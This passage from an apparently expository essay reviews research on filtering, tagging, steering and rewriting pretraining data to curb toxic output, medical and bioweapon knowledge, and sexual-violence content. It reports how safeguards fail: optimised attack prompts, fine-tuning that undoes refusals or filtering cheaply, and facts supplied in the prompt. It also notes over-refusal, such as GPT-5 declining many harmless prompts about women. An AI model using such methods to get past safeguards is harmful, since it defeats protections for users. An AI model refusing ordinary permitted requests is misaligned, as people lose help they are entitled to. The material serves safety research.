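| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 49.6% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | – | – |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
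| Any word on the C4 list | 78.6% | 31.8% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Models trained on less toxic text produced less of it, and the strictest filter cut toxic output roughly in half. Filtering made the models only slightly worse at recognizing toxic text until the last step, when tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced toxic output by another 17 points but nearly tripled the loss in recognition. Most of that loss came from two sets of hateful posts designed to be hard to classify. On the harder set, the score fell from 84.2 with no filter to 75.6 with the strictest, while on a more ordinary set of offensive posts it fell from 91.2 to 89.4. Models trained on little abuse can apparently still recognize crude insults but more often miss disguised ones.

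The word list kept about as much text as scoring whole documents with a 0.5 threshold, and it reduced recognition by the same amount. But it reduced toxic output by only 26%, compared with 35% for document scoring.

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each filter, because training is expensive, so a difference of 1% could be chance. But recognition of toxic text fell at each stricter threshold on both C4 and the Pile, so the trend is probably real. Filtering C4 also lowered scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7% at the strictest threshold. That filter removed nearly two-fifths of the text, and the loss of text alone may explain the lower scores.

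They advised developers to prioritize recognizing toxic text during pretraining and to reduce toxic output afterwards, because other researchers had already reported ways to reduce it. Their own experiments did not test that combination.

### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to a model's training data. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on roughly 20 billion tokens of ordinary text from the C4 dataset. They then trained more copies from scratch on the same text plus posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist, sexist and obscene remarks. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. They trained each version twice.

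As supporters of filtering would expect, the base models' toxic output rose with the share of 4chan text, up to a share of 20%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 31.2 with no 4chan text to 46.1 with 10%. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 minority groups, it rose from 41.4 to 49.5.

Li and colleagues then steered the models by changing their internal activity while the models generated text. A model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts often correspond roughly to directions in that space. Moving a point away from the "toxic" direction should therefore make an abusive continuation less likely.

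The difficulty is that a model has many more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j,

where vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of concept i. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies on the same line as one of them. Suppose that toxicity and religion overlap by 0.8. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes it 8 units away from religion, and it may write worse about religion or avoid the subject. If the overlap is 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units.

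The researchers hypothesized that a concept with few examples in the training data shares its direction with more common concepts, and that more examples would separate them. They tested this in a toy model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. When the training data contained few examples of one group of patterns, those patterns were highly entangled. As the researchers added examples of that group, its entanglement dropped sharply towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8.

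The evidence from the language models is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless statements. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, one of 384 small components in the model. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. This gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 best heads.

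They also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxic direction in each model. The clean model's list included "Sex" and "Gay", which suggests that the model partly confused abuse with subjects that abusive people often bring up. In the 4chan model's list, both words were gone and "stupid" and "worst" had appeared, but so had "Jew" and "Jews", presumably because 4chan posts so often abuse Jewish people. Training on more toxic examples seems to have separated toxicity from some subjects while tying it to another. A more accurate probe also doesn't show that the direction overlaps less with everything else, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

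The effect of steering is clearer. The loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

| Share of 4chan text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
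| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Even with weak steering, the 10% model became less toxic than the clean model on both tests, at nearly the same loss. Stronger steering damaged the 10% model more than the clean model. Under strong steering, the 10% model typically gave the correct next token only about half the probability that it gave without steering (e^−0.61 ≈ 0.54). It is therefore fairer to compare the two models where their losses are similar. The 10% model with medium steering scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, against 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering. On RealToxicityPrompts it scored 14.3 against 13.3, so it was no longer less toxic. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, which may have helped the 10% model on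 that test.

Direct preference optimisation, the method that Latitude used to reduce clichés, lowered the clean model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts only slightly, from 31.2 to 29.7, but lowered the 10% model's from 46.1 to 13.0. The two models had almost the same loss afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples left their toxicity scores much closer together, at 28.0 for the clean model and 25.8 for the 10% model. The preference training result gives some support to Jeff Wu's proposal to leave undesirable documents in pretraining and teach good behaviour later.

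With steering, the benefit peaked at a 10% share of toxic text. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the clean model. After preference training, shares of 10% and 15% did about equally well, and 20% did slightly worse.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding text automatically optimised to make the model comply. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

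The 10% figure is a poor guide for other developers, and the researchers say that each should find the best share by experiment. One reason is that C4's word-list filter leaves it with unusually little toxic text, so the 4chan posts may have supplied vocabulary that most web collections already include.

The experiment raised the share of toxic text and the number of toxic examples together, so it can't show which of them matters. A share of 10% came to about 2.2 billion tokens. If the number matters, a collection of ten trillion tokens would contain that much toxic text at a share of only 0.02%, and a developer would not need to add any.

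### Filtering, rewriting and refusing

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering with several ways of keeping the information in harmful text. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights, mostly on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. Two classifiers gave each document a risk score from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. They then changed the training data in stages.

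They began by keeping only documents that scored 0. Next, they had a language model rewrite documents that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining why the matter was sensitive. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons. They then turned those dialogues into "moral education" articles, which explain why the behaviour is wrong.

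The last change was to insert a warning tag at random places in harmful text, with the tags making up 5% of the text's length. When the trained model writes, a search program considers several continuations at each step and discards the half after which the model gives the tag the highest probability.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
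| Only documents with a risk score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and the search that avoids them | 8.4% |

The paper describes moral education as the largest gain, but its 5.1-point reduction was smaller than those from rewriting or refusals. The order of the additions may also matter, because each had less left to improve than the one before. Tagging had to start in pretraining to work this well. When the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

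All these figures come from models that had gone through ordinary post-training, including training to refuse, and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, the models complied with almost no harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data, so users of the original chatbot wouldn't notice the differences in the table. The mathematics fine-tuning then undid much of the standard model's training to refuse. The table therefore shows how well good behaviour lasts when someone adapts a model for another purpose, as Latitude did with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

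The choice of pretraining text may matter less for a finished product. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered discussion of AI, rather than toxic text, out of the training data and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training.

Filtering alone made the model in *Safety Pretraining* more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never read harmful text has had no chance to learn how to respond to it. The filter's breadth may also have contributed. The team designed it to catch as much harmful text as possible, even if it also flagged harmless pages, and a score of 1 was enough to exclude a document. The filter probably removed a good deal of topical text, such as articles that describe a crime and condemn it, from which a model could learn a decent response.

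Automatic scoring can also be badly wrong. One model tested as a scorer gave 4 out of 5 to a page about motorised sunglasses, on the grounds that the page suggested self-harm.

A five-point rise from one pair of models could be due to chance, but a follow-up makes that less likely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same design and again found that the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The safest base models were trained only on safe text for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining and on the rewritten documents and refusals after that. The two studies share several researchers and much of their data, so the second is not an independent replication.

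The finding also seems to contradict the earlier one that stricter filters give milder output, probably because the studies measured different failures. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied with requests for harmful text. Longpre and colleagues included harmless openings among their prompts, and filtering substantially reduced abuse in the responses to those. Li's base model was also least toxic when its training data contained no 4chan posts. Filtering can evidently make a model less likely to produce abuse that nobody asked for, but more likely to produce it on request. The disappointing result for filtering in *Safety Pretraining* therefore tells us little about the AI Dungeon players who met sexual scenes they had not asked for.

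The evidence on how filtering affects knowledge is mixed. In *Safety Pretraining*, the average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the unfiltered model and 42.7% for the one trained only on safe text, and rewriting raised it to 43.5%. Rewriting slightly lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Sam and colleagues found the opposite on that test, where a model that read rewritten text and refusals from the start scored 12.7% and one that read only safe text scored 6.0%. Both results are weak evidence about knowledge of sexual violence, because these tests hardly cover it.

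Training on refusals might also make a model turn away people who need help. Maini and colleagues checked this with 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. They report no loss of helpfulness in their discussion of the results, but a modest loss in their introduction.

### Tags and masked tokens

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used tagging before *Safety Pretraining* did. The researchers trained models of only 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. Across 4,096 passages that the model wrote with only the "good" marker as a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way.

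Filtering was the second-best method for reducing toxicity, but the filtered model did worse on a reading test, while the tagged one did about as well as the ordinary model. Adding the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training worked less well than using them throughout. Korbak and colleagues also had another model search for prompts that would provoke abusive replies. The tagged model resisted these prompts much better than the ordinary one, but its replies were still getting worse after ten rounds.

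Tagging keeps the documents in the training data and could, in principle, record more than whether a sentence is good or bad. A developer might mark a passage as testimony, a court's finding or pornography, which would give the model some information about the passage's purpose that the words alone may not supply. But the model still learns to write everything it was trained on, and anyone who has its weights can supply the "bad" marker instead of the "good" one.

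Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid that weakness. Like the goldfish loss, their method leaves some tokens out of the training calculation, but the ones it leaves out are those a classifier has marked as risky. The model reads those tokens and is trained to predict only what comes after them. For example, if a judgment quotes a complainant's account and then gives the court's reasons, the model would have to use the account to predict the reasons, but would never be trained to write the account.

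The researchers continued training a partly trained model with a billion weights on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. This model recognised toxic comments better than one trained on the same text in the usual way, and it produced toxic text less often. Training on only the harmless sentences from those Reddit documents did not improve recognition. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model must be trained on real examples of abuse to recognise it.

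Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for giving risky tokens a high probability. The penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because so many ordinary sentences resemble the risky ones. The method also depends on a classifier that can correctly mark risky tokens, which is hard to do in text about sex, as the C4 list and its successors show.

### Rewriting toxic passages

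Another alternative to deletion is to change the toxic words and keep the rest. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite hate speech in milder terms. A second, smaller model, trained on the original hate speech, helped to identify tokens that were likely to be toxic, and the program lowered their probability during the rewriting. It produced several versions of each text and ranked them by

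λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s,

where t is the version's toxicity score, s its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ the weight given to mildness. The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on the winning versions. For the largest GPT-2 model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 42% to 18%.

The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that fine-tuning on mild text makes a model milder. It doesn't show how a model would turn out if it read the rewritten text instead of the original throughout pretraining. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) came closer to testing this, and its less favourable results suggest that rewriting is not always better than deletion. It used a small training collection in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Having a large model rewrite those sentences slightly improved general performance but reduced the trained model's bias surprisingly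 little, perhaps because the text took on the large model's own biases. Deleting the sentences reduced bias significantly but slightly worsened performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences worsened performance as much without reducing bias to the same extent.

Another drawback of rewriting sensitive text is that the exact words may matter. Maini and colleagues instructed their rewriting model to make each sentence safe even when read on its own. A court's finding that a particular act took place, or a survivor's plain description of it, cannot meet that standard without losing the facts. Rewritten testimony would no longer be the survivor's own account, and a model trained on it might learn to describe assaults more vaguely than victims do.

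### From hate speech to sexual violence

Toxicity scores are an imperfect measure of how sensitive a text is. Perspective scores text for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. A calmly written judgment in a rape trial may contain none of these and pass the filter, while a consensual sex scene in coarse language may be removed. Similarly, a model's story that presents coercion in tender, romantic language could receive a low score, so a drop in a model's toxicity scores might reflect more polite wording rather than safer content.

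Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, which gives some evidence that bears more directly on kinds of sensitive text. Books scored much higher than other sources for toxic and sexual content. Removing them took out 7% of the text and reduced toxic output by 6.2%, but it also lowered recognition by 1.3% and question-answering scores by 2.7%. Removing legal text, which was mostly court filings, opinions and patents, took out 9% and raised toxic output by 0.8%. That increase is hard to distinguish from no change, since removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the text, raised toxic output by 4.2%.

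Court records probably contributed little to the models' toxic output, while novels contributed some and were also more useful for training. The study did not count sexual violence separately, and most court records concern other matters.

Steering also transfers poorly from toxicity to sexual violence. Toxicity is largely a manner of speaking, so a model that avoids it can still discuss almost anything. But steering a model away from the whole subject of sexual violence would affect advice to a survivor as much as an unwanted scene in a game. A useful steering direction would separate descriptions meant to excite from those meant to inform. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, a model would need plenty of examples of both to form such a direction, but they did not test this.

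Refusals have a similar limitation. The harmful requests that Maini and colleagues generated included sexual content, and a model that learns to refuse them can easily start refusing harmless questions on the same subject. In tests by Wyer and colleagues, GPT-5 already refused 11.5% of bare prompts about women.

The results on recognition may transfer better, at least in part. A model probably needs real accounts of grooming or coercion to recognise them, just as it needs real examples of abuse to recognise abuse. But court judgments and testimony could supply many of those accounts, so this is a much stronger argument for keeping text that discusses sexual violence than for keeping violent pornography. Filtering out a whole factual subject raises different problems because, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out, a model can easily distinguish text on a subject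 it was not trained on, while toxic text consists largely of familiar words.

The models that these researchers trained from scratch had at most 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models represent text in more dimensions, so their concepts can overlap less. With a very large number of concepts and M dimensions, the greatest overlap between any two concepts is at least about 1/√M. This minimum is 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues give for their model, and 0.008 for a model with 16,384. Real models may not come close to this minimum, and the toy model's average overlap was nearly twice its minimum. But larger models also train on far more text, which includes more toxic examples in total, so deliberately adding such text will probably help them less.

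Leaving bad text in the training data may also do less harm to larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared raw web text with versions filtered for quality. The unfiltered text gave better results only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. However, the study measured how well models predict text, and a model that does this well can still produce abuse that nobody requested.

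The case for keeping toxic text also depends on someone steering or further training the model afterwards. Without steering, Li's 10% model scored nearly 50% higher for toxicity than the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts. A short instruction to be respectful lowered its score to 24.8, below the clean model's 31.0 with the same instruction, but developers can omit the instruction through carelessness or remove it out of malice. In *Safety Pretraining*, fine-tuning on mathematics unintentionally weakened refusals. A company that offers only a finished chatbot, and tests it after every change, can therefore rely on later training more safely than one that publishes a base model for others to use in games and toys.

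## Experiments that remove a whole subject: medicine and biology

Filtering out toxic text changes how politely a model writes. Researchers have separately tested whether a developer can keep a model ignorant of a subject, mainly using medicine and the biology behind biological weapons. Both subjects have established facts and existing exams, so ignorance is easier to measure than it would be for sexual violence.

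### Removing medicine by document or by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to train models that knew little about medicine but as much about biology as usual. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Medicine stood in for more dangerous subjects, which models this small would hardly have learned even without filtering.

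The simplest method is to remove every document that a classifier marks as medical. This removed 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, and many of the remaining documents still contained a medical sentence or two. A model can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

They therefore trained another classifier to mark individual tokens, and used its marks in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens but is not trained to predict them, much as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with toxic Reddit comments. Token removal also replaces each marked token with a placeholder. If "antibiotics" is marked in the sentence "She finished the antibiotics and went back to work," loss masking still lets the model use the word to predict the rest of the sentence,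 and the model may learn a little about the word that way. With token removal, the model sees only the placeholder.

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford measured ignorance in units of computing power. Suppose that a filtered model took an amount C_f to train, and that an unfiltered model needs only C_u to predict medical text equally well. Then

slowdown = C_f / C_u.

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold for removing documents and over 7,000-fold for removing tokens. Computing power grows with the square of a model's size when the training text grows in proportion, as it did here. Since √7,000 is about 84, the largest token-filtered model predicted medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model 84 times smaller, with some 22 million weights. The largest document-filtered model did roughly as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights.

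The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions, the token-filtered models' answers were at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Some answers were gibberish, but others were fluent and false, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer. A survivor who asks how soon after an assault she needs treatment to prevent HIV would be better off with a refusal than with a false answer.

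In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar experiment with document filtering and measured the side effects in more detail. The filter made models worse at medical questions. The decline on biology questions was roughly a quarter to a third as large, and performance on other subjects hardly changed. Sexual violence is closely related to sex education, family law and the psychology of trauma, so a filter strict enough to remove it would probably make models somewhat worse at all three.

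A filter for sexual violence would also have worse labels. Even though medical words are distinctive, Rathi and Radford's classifier got about 11% of its training labels wrong. When they deliberately added a few more errors, filtering became much less effective. Stricter filtering can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more text that the developer wants to keep. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was also about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. That is discouraging for companies like Latitude, which can clean only the text they add at the end.

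### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

Jeff Wu had argued that a model should first learn the undesirable material and then the right response to it. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model trained without that material could still learn the response. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and follow ordinary instructions, then tested them on new examples of both.

The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary instructions barely more often. Loss masking did slightly worse than no filter. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly, refusing ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

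Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes refusal easy because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. This would also leave the model poor at distinguishing topics within the removed subject, a drawback they confirmed with small models. The token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

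Removing sexual violence from the training data would suit a developer who wants the model to decline the whole subject, as a toy maker might, but not one who wants it to explain how to report a rape and decline to write a violent scene. The model could probably tell those two requests apart by their ordinary words, but it couldn't reliably explain how to report a rape.

### Dangerous biology and the open book

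*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), tested filtering on larger models, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. The team wanted to remove biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter first searched for about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and so passed. A classifier could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones.

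The strictest version did not use the classifier, and it removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of documents there.

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the standard test of such knowledge before they could use it, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On the revised test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. General knowledge barely changed, although the team's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* reports slight losses with the strictest filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect at Anthropic. On a related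 test where guessing scores 25%, filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%.

The blog post concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That may be right for biological weapons, but general tests are poor evidence for the same conclusion about sexual violence. They rarely include questions about how to preserve evidence after an assault or what a protection order does, so a filter could remove all of that information without changing the scores.

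Filtering also held up well when the researchers tried to undo it. After further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing time for such an attack costs about $50. Finding the right text is a more serious obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the papers and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to put together.

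Anyone who wants violent erotica to train on can find it free, and may not need much. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with a billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Part of that gain surely came from learning the papers' style, which is quicker to learn than medicine, but style is much of what a writer of fiction wants. Latitude fine-tuned GPT-2 on more than 60 times as much text as the filtered model needed. Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement to about two million tokens by regularly training the model to do *worse* on some of the removed documents, but that is still less than Latitude used.

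The main weakness of filtering was that a model could still use the missing facts if they were in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the right one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this improvement, but fine-tuning undid that protection. No defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together.

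In a game, this means that a player's own writing, or one unlucky passage from the model, could supply what the filter had removed. But it also means that a professional who provides the text, such as a lawyer pasting in a judgment, would probably still get a usable summary from a filtered model. Filtering does more harm to people who have only a question, such as a survivor who doesn't know the legal term for what happened to her.

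A developer might also be able to avoid using the same filter for every customer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models that store virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate modules. With a module switched off, the model did about as poorly on that subject as if the subject had been filtered out of its training data. A developer could then use one model for both a law firm, with a sexual violence module switched on, and a toy, with that module switched off. The method has to sort text by subject during training, which would be harder for sexual violence than for nuclear physics.

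### Knowledge and tendency

These successes seem to conflict with the experiments on toxic text, in which filtering sometimes made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested several models from Maini and colleagues. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

Their explanation is that filtering works on knowledge but not on tendencies. Knowledge consists of precise facts, each of which comes from a small number of documents. A model that has never read how to grow a certain virus can't work it out from general reading. Insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request doesn't require precise facts. Any model that can write fluently can do these things, so a little fine-tuning or a clever prompt is enough to make it do them.

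O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but other results fit it. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. When they removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at the others, so knowledge of one family did little to make up for missing data on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges that filtering works better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

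The line between the two is not entirely clear. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree that filtering works for whole fields of science and engineering, which is unsurprising because the lead researchers are the same. But they add that it has not produced durable safeguards for niche scientific topics, which are surely knowledge. Perhaps a niche topic is easy to reconstruct from the field around it. If so, a subject's size and isolation matter as well as its precision, and sexual violence is not isolated from the rest of what people write about.

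### Which of the two is sexual violence?

Some sensitive text is plainly knowledge. A model can't guess precise facts such as the legal definition of consent in a given country, the time limit for a forensic examination, the number of a helpline or the name of the victim in a particular case. Advice to abusers on avoiding detection is also knowledge, and it is the clearest case in which filtering would protect people, because it is harmful, specific and fairly rare.

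An unwanted scene in a story looks much more like a tendency than a piece of information. The AI Dungeon player whose dragon ride turned sexual did not receive any information. The scene needed only ordinary words for bodies, fear and force, which a model learns from thrillers, news reports and love stories. Removing every account of sexual violence from the training data would leave those words and most of the ways of combining them.

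Roland and colleagues trained small models on two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 themes, leaving some themes out. A model that had read no stories about deadlines predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. In Rathi and Radford's terms, that is a slowdown of about 1.5, compared with 30 or 7,000 for medicine. The comparison is rough, since these models had only 26 million weights and the stories resembled one another. A deadline is also a much milder theme than an assault. Still, the result suggests that a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of plot far more easily than an unfamiliar science.

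There is still a good case for filtering. Pornography and violent erotica are genres with their own vocabulary, stock characters and order of events, and a model has to be trained on some of them to imitate them well. Count Grey's crimes turned up in AI Dungeon because the model had been trained on text about him. A model without such training might still write a scene of coercion, but probably less often and less explicitly. Longpre and colleagues found that stricter filters roughly halved toxic output, so filtering can evidently weaken a tendency, even if not permanently. A game company that controls its own model may care more about how often players see such a scene than about whether a determined attacker could produce one.

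Writing a scene of sexual violence where it isn't wanted seems to reflect a model's tendencies more than its knowledge, while survivors and lawyers mostly need its knowledge. Filtering the whole subject out of the training data would therefore be most effective at removing the text that does the most good.

### Images made from harmless parts

Experiments with image generators test more directly whether a model can produce something absent from its training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on collections of up to about eight million captioned images. A safety classifier had flagged 1.2% of the original images for content such as violence, nudity or weapons. The researchers removed the flagged images or added copies of them, trained a new model on each version, and had each model produce 10,000 images. Nine-tenths of the prompts were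 attempts to get unsafe content.

| Training images | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 9.6% flagged | 26.4% |
| 5% flagged | 25.5% |
| 1.2% flagged (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| None flagged | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged | 23.1% |

The first five rows used images that other AI models had generated. Filtering clearly lowered the rate, but it was still 13.6% with the strictest filter. Unsafe images that the filter missed are unlikely to explain the remaining rate, because only 1.0% of the images that passed the ordinary filter were classified as unsafe by at least two of the other three classifiers.

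Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model assembles unsafe pictures from parts that are safe on their own. A generator that has learned about knives from pictures of kitchens and about people from portraits can combine the two when prompted. The researchers reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others, and did not trace any picture to its parts. The generator also used a separate, already trained program to interpret prompts. Replacing that program with one designed to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate of unsafe pictures from 16.6% to 9.6%, so some of the material missing from the training pictures may have come from what the original program had learned about language.

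Sexual content and nudity followed the training data more closely than any other category, while hateful and humiliating images hardly followed it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples of naked bodies to depict them, whereas humiliation depends on how familiar things are arranged. If text works in a similar way, removing pornography from the training data would make a model's scenes less explicit but would have less effect on the coercion in them.

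The classifier judged about 1% of the images from the 1,000 harmless prompts unsafe regardless of the training data, which is about its error rate. Friedrich and colleagues infer that ordinary users would not notice the difference. A test of 1,000 prompts can't establish that, because it would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

The argument for exclusion assumes that a model cannot repeat text it never read. This holds fairly well for isolated facts, unless someone puts them in the prompt. The evidence from stories and images is against it for scenes that nobody has written before. Removing examples makes a model less likely to produce such a scene, but it can still do so.

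### Does filtering weaken as models improve?

In these experiments, filtering appears to work better on larger models. Wu had predicted that it would work less well on better models, because they can infer more from neighbouring text. The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured grew with every increase in model size. Roland and colleagues found that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the gap on viral proteins grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

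Some of this growth in the slowdown comes from how researchers measure it. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by about the same amount at a billion weights as at 113 million. The slowdown can still grow, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last. Suppose that the first tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.5 and the next lowers it by 0.25. A filter that raises the loss by 0.25 in both ranges then causes a slowdown of about three times (√10) in the first and ten times in the second.

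Filtered models keep learning as they grow, even when the gap between them and unfiltered models widens. When Maiwald and colleagues enlarged their models, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 on a scale that measures how well they predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones, which had read some close relatives of viral proteins but no viral proteins themselves, improved by 0.071, or 36% as much. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also kept getting better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Wu was therefore right that a better model infers more about what it has not read, but wrong, at least at these sizes, to expect it to catch up with a model that has read it.

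The risk of unwanted scenes depends on what the filtered model can do, not on how far it lags behind another model. A large model that has read no sexual violence may write about it less convincingly than an equally large model that has, but still far more convincingly than GPT-2 did. In the image experiment, which is the closest to this question, tripling the generator's size to 3.6 billion weights made almost no difference. When trained without flagged images, the larger model had an unsafe rate of 16.3% and the smaller one 16.6%.

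Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, which might be capable enough to learn a subject from the few passages that slip through, or from a search tool. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for GPT-OSS, a much larger model, but developers publish too little about their filters to show why. They also leave open whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice. For sexual violence, a direct test would train pairs of models at increasing sizes, one with the sensitive text and one without, and count how often each adds a violent sexual scene to a story that did not call for one.

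## Kumma: a children's toy that talked about sex

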